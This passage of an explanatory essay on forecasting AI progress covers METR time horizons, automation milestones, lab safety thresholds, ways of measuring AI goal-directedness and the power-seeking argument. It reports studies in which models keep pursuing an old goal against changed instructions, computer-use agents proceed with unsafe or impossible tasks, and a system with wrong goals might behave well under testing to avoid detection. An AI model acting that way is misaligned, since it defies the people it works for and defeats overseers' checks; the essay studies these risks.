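months apart. GPT-5's two horizons differ by a factor of 5.5, or about two and a half doublings. Someone who predicts "eight-hour tasks" without giving a success rate has therefore left the date open by about nine months at the current pace. That is a small ambiguity compared with the decades between some definitions of AGI.

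### Forecasts in hours

Respondents to LEAP's eighth survey, which included the AGI question, also forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR posted a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

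The median expert expected the time to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December. That requires a doubling about every seven months, almost exactly the old trend. The same experts gave a 50% chance that a model would reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030, which would mean growth slowing to roughly one doubling every three years. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, and the public in 2037.

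METR's May result is the latest published 80% figure for a named model, but there are two rough ways to estimate the November record. If the record doubled every 3.6 months after 8 May, it had reached about 11 hours by November. If the 27-hour model has the same ratio between its two horizons as GPT-5, its 80% horizon is about 5 hours. The trend has already passed eight hours on the higher estimate and would do so early in 2027 on the lower one.

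The forecasts and the result are in the same unit, so almost all of the error comes from expecting AI to improve too slowly rather than from unclear wording. Being able to tell these apart is the main benefit of a precise measure. The same experts' median forecast of 2050 for a panel majority agreeing that AGI exists isn't necessarily as wrong, because it also depends on how task length relates to the rest of office work.

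Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, found similar errors when he scored forecasts in October 2026:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours by May |
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

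He says nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. But he notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment by now. Underestimating AI's test results therefore didn't mean underestimating its economic effect, at least over this period.

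A similar surprise followed LEAP's fourth survey, which covered AI research and ran in November and December 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast a score of 14% on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

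Progress expected to take five years had apparently taken weeks, but the set contained only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved problems. A reader commented that the previous four best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. The institute also warned that the problems change over time. Todd's figure of 53% for the same benchmark is presumably for a different selection of problems. If a question had given only the benchmark's name, people could have disagreed about which score counted.

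### Running out of tasks

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member revisits forecasts for 2026 made on 14 January and finds, only a month later, that those for software engineering are much too conservative.

Better models have to be tested on longer tasks, and people have to be paid to do those tasks too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR has therefore relied increasingly on estimates of how long tasks take people. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which describes the larger task set METR adopted in January, reports that METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the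 November set are also estimates.

A test can't show how capable a model is if the model passes almost everything on it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the January task set as nearly saturated within weeks, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on it are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. By September, METR (2026) was basing its assessment of the next version, Mythos 5.1, mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. METR ran only a few tests itself.

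Some important work is also hard to score, whatever the task's length. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers judge them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year earlier. It is hard to fit a trend to so few tasks of this kind.

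### Software tasks and ordinary work

The horizon has excellent construct validity for the software tasks in METR's collection. The main objection is that readers take it to measure work in general. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested whether the results generalize, using less detailed data from other areas, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths, and METR expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

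This is a good reply to the objection that only software shows exponential growth, but a weaker defence of the current 3.6-month pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. Other abilities may still be improving more slowly.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while an employee often has to find out what a colleague wants. METR acknowledges that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program tests it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although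 two have the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference using data from OpenAI and Google on tasks the companies' staff had given to models. According to Faisal's summary of the results, the horizon at 80% success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

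A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the gap stays constant, real work lags the benchmark by only 18 months at the current pace, and forecasts based on the benchmark are off by that much. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, in which case adding a fixed delay would not correct them. A forecast depends much more on whether the gap is stable than on its current size.

The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam had no METR measurements for the newest models and extrapolated from Epoch's index instead. This gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September. METR's November report gives about that length for 50% success, so the estimate probably overstates what the best models can do on METR's tasks.

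The other reason is that staff may set tasks no model could complete, for example because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. Even a few such tasks shorten an 80% horizon a lot. If 10% of tasks at every length are impossible, the model has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which on GPT-5's curve cuts the horizon from 25 minutes to 11. If 20% were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. To find out how much this matters, companies could have skilled people attempt a sample of the tasks that models failed.

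The choice of human testers also changes the numbers. METR's contractors are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code would be faster, so a two-hour horizon represents less than two hours of an experienced employee's work. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that METR let people use language models on some tasks, whereas WeirdML's baseline is a typical AI researcher working without AI. People finish sooner with AI help, which makes the model's horizon shorter. A constant bias like this would make a forecast earlier or later but wouldn't change the trend.

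In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects to drawing a trend at all, because no measure of AI capability has equal units as temperature does. Doubling the time horizon from one hour to two may therefore be a smaller or larger improvement than doubling it from 16 to 32. METR argues for an exponential curve because it fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That supports using the curve to predict the horizon in hours, but it doesn't show how much more research a lab could automate with each doubling, which any forecast of automated research needs to estimate.

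### Taking away the people

Another approach is to define a milestone by the work AI replaces. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, proposed three such milestones in 2026, quoted in Cunningham's collection of definitions. She asks what would happen to a sector's output if its people, or its AI systems, were removed. Let M be what the AI systems would produce without people, P what the people would produce without AI, and B what both produce together. The last column gives an invented example in which B is 100 and P is 30.

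| Milestone | Condition | Example value of M |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy: AI can just about manage alone | M > 0 | 5 |
| Parity: losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people | M > P | 40 |
| Supremacy: removing the people would raise output | M > B | 105 |

Adequacy could come years before supremacy, and a headline about "fully automated AI research" might refer to either. Under these definitions, automation also need not bring a large gain in speed, since a lab at adequacy would lose 95% of its output without its human staff.

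Parity depends on how well people would work without AI. If a lab reorganizes itself around AI agents and its engineers get out of practice, P falls and parity arrives sooner, even if the AI hasn't improved. P is getting harder to measure. METR used to run experiments that compared developers working with and without AI. By February 2026, according to its progress report, some developers were refusing to take part or holding back tasks because they expected AI to speed up the work, so the experiments probably underestimated the benefit of AI.

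*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario from Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, starts with the superhuman coder as its first milestone. It defines this as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human researcher, including choosing which experiments to run. AI performance on METR's software tasks is fairly good evidence about the first milestone and much weaker evidence about the second.

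The definition of a superhuman AI researcher has changed. Cunningham quotes the original version, which required AI that was faster than the best researcher and cheap enough to run in many copies. The December 2025 version required the AI to be 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) described the milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

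That last description is close to Cotra's parity, but with a stronger human team. A company might prefer the AI long before it had 30 times as many agents working at 30 times the speed. A reader who takes the rough description literally would therefore expect the milestone earlier than someone using the December version.

### How the date moves

In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, he and his colleagues all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues attribute the change mostly to new evidence. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that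 AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%.

They then estimated the date in several ways. They got mid-2028 by extrapolating from staff reports of how much AI helps them, and late 2027 from the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7, gave a median of February 2027. The methods agree fairly well, but several rely on the same METR estimate, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

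Readers can't check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In observations from 23 September, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, then unreleased, could fully automate AI research. The two assessments are compatible, since AI can speed up a lab's research a great deal while the lab still needs people to do some of it.

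The same forecasters give different answers when the milestone changes:

| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | 2030 |
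| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | A majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if it ever does | 2050 |

Changing the milestone from automating research to automating all expert work makes little difference to the AI Futures Project's forecast, because its members expect automated researchers to produce much more capable AI within months. LEAP's experts put 20 years between their two milestones. The gap is partly due to the second milestone being much harder, but it also suggests that many of them don't expect success at software tasks to lead quickly to success at everything else. Two groups could therefore agree on the date of the first milestone and still disagree by decades about the second.

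### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Companies define automated research in their safety policies, using thresholds that are supposed to lead to action when crossed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains this for several months. The framework required tighter security at "High", and a halt to further development at "Critical" until OpenAI had worked out adequate safeguards.

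The two routes to "Critical" differ in timing. A company can test a research agent before relying on it, but it can confirm a sustained fivefold speed-up only after months of very fast progress, so it makes sense to include both. The research-agent criterion gives earlier warning but is vaguer, because someone has to decide what counts as a superhuman scientist, and that person works for a company with an interest in continuing development.

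Anthropic's 2025 policy included a threshold for AI that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company. Naam describes a different threshold, which Anthropic now expects to reach soon, at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. Anthropic could cross either threshold without the other. AI might double the pace while still needing people to choose the experiments, or it might replace junior researchers while a shortage of chips kept progress slow. Neither threshold requires self-sustaining acceleration, since both allow the company to keep adding chips and staff.

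Whether Anthropic has already crossed the second threshold depends on whether the definition counts acceleration from all causes or only from AI. METR's central estimate is that the company's pace of progress has doubled, which would meet the threshold if all causes count. If only AI's contribution counts, the estimate is a factor of 1.7, below the threshold. METR's range for the total is 1.3 to 3, so better measurement could reverse either conclusion, but most of the data that would help is in the redacted passages.

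## Measuring whether an AI system pursues a goal

A company that hands its research over to AI systems needs to know what they will do when nobody is checking. Many predictions of catastrophe assume that such systems will have goals that differ from what their developers intended. But a system can have a goal in one sense of the word and lack it in another. Researchers have also proposed competing measures of goal-directedness, and a high score on one may be irrelevant to a given forecast.

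### What "goal" could mean

An observer who takes what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. In this sense, a goal is part of a description of the system, and the description is justified if it predicts well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares this view, interpretationism, with a narrow form of dispositionalism, on which having a desire means being disposed to act in certain ways. Both views use behavior to test whether a system has a desire.

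A goal could also be an internal state that causes behavior, such as a representation of an outcome that the system uses to choose its actions. Or it could be the training objective, whatever the developers rewarded. The term is similarly ambiguous in biology. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes three contexts in which people attribute goals to organisms, including the debate over whether nonhuman animals are capable of goal-directed behavior.

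An invented example shows how these senses can imply different goals. A program steers a toy mouse through mazes, and its trainers reward it when the mouse reaches the cheese. In every training maze, the cheese is yellow and lies in the north-east corner. Training happens to produce a program that detects yellow and steers the mouse towards anything yellow. An observer who has watched only the training mazes correctly predicts every run by assuming that the mouse is trying to reach the north-east corner. Then someone builds a new maze, with white cheese in the south, a yellow brick in the west and nothing in the north-east.

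| Sense of "goal" | The mouse's goal | Where it points in the new maze |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Cheese | South |
| Internal cause | Something yellow | West |
| Observer's description | The north-east corner | North-east |

The mouse goes west, so the observer can switch to the description "it seeks yellow things", which now matches the cause. But even a description that fits all of the mouse's behavior may not reveal the mechanism, because a program that had memorized the right turns for each maze would behave the same way without representing yellow at all.

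Language models are harder to interpret than animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers can usually guess an animal's drives, such as feeding and fleeing, and then infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, observers know neither, so many combinations of drives and beliefs fit the same behavior. Conversation adds to the difficulty because there is no clear difference between what a chatbot asserts and what it does.

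### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. It describes a system either as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which tries to bring about some outcome. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is far easier to describe as an agent that tries to win at Go than as a device, because the device description is a huge list of numbers.

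The calculation starts by giving the two kinds of description equal probability. The observer then lists many possible devices and many possible agents, and works out how probable the observed actions would be under each list as a whole. If D is that probability for the devices and G is that probability for the agents, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = G / (G + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on paths through a small grid with four colored balloons. Their devices reacted only to the square ahead and their own last move, while their agents headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The table gives the negative logarithms of D and G, so a lower number means a better prediction.

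| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The straight path was about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. The detour shows that a system can be inefficient and still count as an agent if a simple reaction rule would have been unlikely to reach the balloon at all. Because the formula compares only these two descriptions, it can give a high probability to one that predicts badly. For random moves, it gives a 92% probability that the system is a device, although both descriptions predict the moves badly.

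### How much a utility function helps

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) take a particular candidate goal and measure how much it improves predictions. They write the goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time.

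The candidate utility function gives the mouse +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. MacDermott and colleagues then construct a whole family of model mice, one for each level of success at getting cheese, and make each as random as that level of success allows. This avoids assuming that only a competent mouse can have a goal. The model that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time predicts the real mouse best. Its average log probability is

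0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A coin-toss prediction would get ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, because knowing about the cheese helps just as much to predict the second mouse's behavior.

If the observer has no candidate goal in mind, a computer can search a large class of utility functions and report the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of the measure in CliffWorld, a grid in which an agent has to reach a goal square while the wind blows it towards a cliff. Both scores fell as they made the agent's moves more random. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the score for the official goal fell, because more policies now reached it by accident, but the score from the open search stayed high. The agent always went to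 the nearest goal squares, so here, too, the training objective was not the best description of its behaviour; a narrower goal described it better.

The scores depend heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. Any system that acts predictably gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards producing its own text would be uninformative. The scores also depend on the environments in which the system has been observed. In the training mazes, the toy mouse would score the same for cheese, yellow and the north-east corner. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment could separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

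They also prove that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must score at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's. An observer therefore doesn't have to wait years to see evidence of a long-term goal. But a high score for a near-term outcome can't show whether the system is pursuing that outcome for its own sake or as a step towards something more distant.

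### Effort relative to ability

Both of these measures can confuse lack of effort with lack of ability. A beginner who tries hard at chess may play worse than a bored grandmaster. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. If R is the system's average result, R₀ the average result of random actions and R* the best average result that the system's own capabilities allow, then

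goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Suppose random play scores 2 points in a game, an agent's capabilities would allow it to score 10 (R*), and it scores 7. Its goal-directedness is (7 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.625. A weaker agent that also scores 7, but could not have done better, has a goal-directedness of 1. The measure's accuracy depends on the estimate of R*. If a test wrongly put the first agent's limit at 8 points, its measured goal-directedness would rise to 0.83.

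Everitt and colleagues estimate R* by testing the parts of a task separately. They use Blocksworld, a simulated environment in which a model measures and stacks blocks by typing commands. In one task, the model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Each height measurement is noisy, with a typical error of 10%, but the model can repeat measurements without limit.

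To measure a model's capability, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. The average height of the simulated builder's towers gives R*, and a tower of two randomly chosen blocks gives R₀.

A second task was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible, which requires the model to think of many arrangements and compare them. A third also required the model to build the towers, with a 20% chance that a command would go wrong and a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia would appear. The last task combined measuring, planning and building.

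Everitt and colleagues tested eight Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models in March and April 2025, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have fallen slightly short only on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. The length of the text the models had to handle did not explain the drop.

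The scores differed from a ranking by ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to a given plan, but did no better than other models when they also had to make the plan, so their scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar on a separate test of persistence, in which a tower of blocks kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

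All eight models are now old, so the scores matter less than the method. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before answering, because these kept making up the environment's replies. The method also assumes that models try harder on the short tests than on the long task. If a model made equally little effort on both, the researchers would underestimate its ability and give it the top score for effort.

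A low score also has more than one possible explanation. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early may be doing what it was trained to do. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure effort only towards the goal in the prompt, not towards any goal that training may have instilled.

### Looking inside the model

If a goal is an internal cause, observing behavior isn't enough to identify it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., February 2026) combined behavioral tests with measurements of a model's internal activity. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, is a small open model from OpenAI. It moved through mazes one square at a time towards a goal square. The researchers showed it the whole maze as text because even GPT-5.1 Thinking returned to known dead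 ends when part of the maze was hidden.

The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated, reflected or transposed a maze, or swapped the start and the goal. A mouse that sought the north-east corner would have failed when these changes moved the goal elsewhere, so the result suggests that the model was responding to the layout of the task and not to an incidental feature such as which corner held the goal.

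Arghal and colleagues then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned from its training text that keys are worth having in games.

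They trained probes, which are small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. The best probe correctly identified what was in each square, such as a wall or the goal, about 70% of the time. Its estimate of the goal's location was off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes. Other probes predicted the model's next move with 66% accuracy from its activity just after it finished reasoning. They got the first five moves right about 7% of the time from its activity before it began reasoning, compared with 0.1% for random guesses.

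The behavioral evidence was broadly consistent with the internal evidence. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the map that the probe decoded from its activity. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% were correct on the decoded map. The model may have made these mistakes because it was heading for the goal with a faulty map, but a purely behavioral score would count them as a failure to pursue the goal.

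But the agreement is weaker than these figures suggest. The real maze predicted about 87% of the model's moves, more than the decoded map did. Some matches must also be coincidences, because there are only four possible moves and a wrong move will often happen to fit a wrong map. Arghal and colleagues got a better match by allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes any move more likely to count as correct.

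More importantly, they did not show that the decoded map causes the moves. They replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the model's own position was different. This had no effect when they did it in a single layer, at the points where the probes had read the map. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain other points. The probes also show where the goal square is and what the model will do next, but not why it heads for that square, and the obvious explanation is that it was told to in the prompt.

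### Does it matter who is looking?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that there is no objective way to measure goal-directedness. On this view, a score shows how well a system fits an observer's model of it, and an observer who looks for purposeful behavior will find some.

They support this with several awkward cases. If a maze contains no cheese, wandering about is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so a mouse that wants cheese looks like one that doesn't. If a mouse eats the cheese, its goal might have been that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and one can always describe the goal in more detail. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. They also argue that looking inside a system doesn't help, because different mechanisms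 can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a second program could not tell from a network's weights which task it had learned.

Some of these cases are weaker objections than others. MacDermott and colleagues' measure scores zero in the maze without cheese, which is correct if the score represents evidence, because that maze provides no evidence about a taste for cheese. The experiment with the networks shows that goals are hard to read from raw weights, but Arghal and colleagues read a model's activity during a task and could at least find the target. The problem of choosing between descriptions is real, however, and Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities depend on the observer.

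The observer's list of possible agents can greatly affect the result. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, the system heads for one balloon, then turns round and goes to another. If the list includes only agents with a fixed goal, the agent description scores 92.1 and the device description 64.5 (lower is better), so the system looks like a device. If the list also includes agents that change their goals, the agent score improves to 30.3, and the same path becomes overwhelming evidence that the system is an agent.

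The concept can still be useful for prediction, because the two observers' models are not equally good. All three numbers measure how well a model predicted the same moves, and the model with changing goals clearly did best. Weather forecasts also depend on the forecaster's model, and people learn which forecasters to trust by comparing forecasts with the weather. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness may be practically useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. But their argument does rule out quoting a score as a fact about a system without saying which outcomes and alternatives the observer considered.

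Even an observer with an ideal model faces a more serious limit on prediction. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an observer can infer about an AI's choices in new conditions after seeing everything it does in familiar ones. The paper assumes that the AI picks whatever action it expects to have the best result and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the familiar conditions.

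In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies naturally. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure constant. The gap is the AI's estimate of how much better the first treatment is than the second for these patients, on a scale from −1 to 1. The table shows what the AI's past behavior implies about the gap.

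| What the observer knows | Possible range of the gap |
|---|---|
| The AI's aim, and what the second drug does | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The same, but the AI may aim at a closely related proxy | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| Only that something about blood pressure has changed | −1 to 1 |

Past behavior narrows the range in the first two cases, but the range still includes zero, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI would choose. In the last case, past behavior doesn't help at all. Bellot and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the observer doesn't know how the conditions have changed. In other examples, the evidence rules some actions out, and watching the AI in more environments can narrow the range further. These limits are a bigger problem for a forecaster than the observer's choice of model, because the most important predictions are about situations that nobody has been able to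 test, such as one where an AI has far more power than any before it.

### Starting from the risk argument

If the right description depends on what the observer wants to predict, one could begin with the prediction. AI safety researchers have debated this online. Some take a "forward" approach, in which they start from intuitions about what it is to have a goal, make them precise, and then check whether the arguments about risk still hold. In the "backward" approach, researchers start from those arguments and ask what property an AI system must have for them to hold.

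One researcher tried the backward approach and gave it up. He looked at the argument that a system with almost any goal would have reason to improve itself, and asked which feature of goal-directedness the argument depended on. The only answer he found was that a goal-directed system does things that help it reach its goal, which was the intuition he had hoped to clarify. He concluded that the work had to start from the intuitions.

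Another replied that agency, like democracy, is a cluster of traits, so it was a mistake to look for one fundamental property. Researchers could ask which traits a dangerous system would need, such as making long-term plans, and which of these add a lot to the danger but little to the system's usefulness. Developers could then try to train systems without those traits. A third participant worried that testing definitions against intuitions would exclude some that suit the risk arguments. The first researcher largely agreed with both and conceded that the distinction between forward and backward had been shaky.

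The backward approach is better for forecasting, provided it looks for a cluster of traits. It explicates the concept for a stated purpose, and a forecaster doesn't need a definition that also covers thermostats and bacteria. But it risks circularity. If someone defines a goal-directed system as one that behaves dangerously, goal-directed systems are dangerous by definition, and the hard question becomes whether anyone will build one. Researchers therefore need traits they can look for without assuming that goal-directed systems are dangerous.

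### Effort on a task and a goal of its own

Many risk arguments depend on the system having a goal that persists across tasks and changes in instructions, and that guides it in unfamiliar situations. High effort on an assigned task is not evidence of such a goal. A taxi driver who takes every passenger by the fastest route would score close to 1 on Everitt and colleagues' measure without having a destination of their own.

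Persistence over a long task isn't enough to show that a model pursues a goal either. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximize profits in a simulated investment fund, while messages from stakeholders and others pressed them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, all the newer models they tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept to the assigned goal almost perfectly. But when a model took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted from the goal, it often continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this across the fund experiments.

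In another experiment, the researchers let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its standing instructions to tell it to minimize emissions. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept seeking profit. They were more likely continuing the pattern in the record of their earlier actions than pursuing a goal of their own, though someone who saw only the later steps might conclude that they were defying their instructions. Starting a fresh conversation with the new instructions would help to distinguish these explanations, because a goal that came from the record should disappear without it.

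AI agents can still do harm when they pursue goals that people assigned them. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-use agents on tasks that were unsafe, contradictory or impossible, such as creating a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition on a disk. On average, the agents showed an intention to proceed anyway in 80.8% of cases. The lowest figure was 63.3%, for Claude Opus 4. This is the relevant kind of evidence for forecasting accidents with such agents over the next year, whether or not the agents have goals of their own.

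A forecast that depends on lasting goals needs a different test. MacDermott and colleagues' measure compares how well a utility function predicts a system's choices with how well random guessing does. Researchers could adapt it by replacing random guessing with a prediction based on the system's instructions, then measuring how much the utility function improves that prediction. They would look for the function in one set of tasks and conversations and test it on another set with different instructions. If the same function improved the predictions in both sets, that would be evidence of a disposition that persists across tasks.

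An invented calculation shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain model has a lasting goal of its own. The model then gets a high score for effort on assigned tasks. If 80% of models with such a goal would score that high, and so would 80% of models without one, the probability stays at 10%. Now suppose the adapted test finds a function that predicts the model's choices across tasks, and that this would happen with 60% of models that have a lasting goal and 5% of those that don't. The probability rises to

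0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.57

If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to about 4%. But as Arghal and colleagues point out, a system with the wrong goals might behave well during a test because doing so serves those goals. If that reduced the test's chance of detecting a lasting goal from 60% to 10%, finding nothing would lower the forecaster's probability only from 10% to 9.5%. Behavioral tests are least informative about the systems that worry people most, which is the best reason to keep studying their internals.

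## Power-seeking: from a formal definition to a probability of catastrophe

Even if a test found that an AI system had a lasting goal of its own, a forecaster would still need a reason to expect harm from it. The usual reason is that power helps with almost any goal, so the system will probably seek power whatever its goal is, and may take it from people. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Alexander Turner and colleagues defined power mathematically and proved a theorem about it, while Joseph Carlsmith used the informal idea to argue for a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. The theorem is exact, but it supports estimates like Carlsmith's much less than it seems to.

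### Power as a formula

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that take an agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, which represents how well that state serves the agent's goal. Let R(s) be the reward for state s, and V(s) the largest total reward that an agent starting in s can collect, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Power is then an average over many possible reward functions:

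POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

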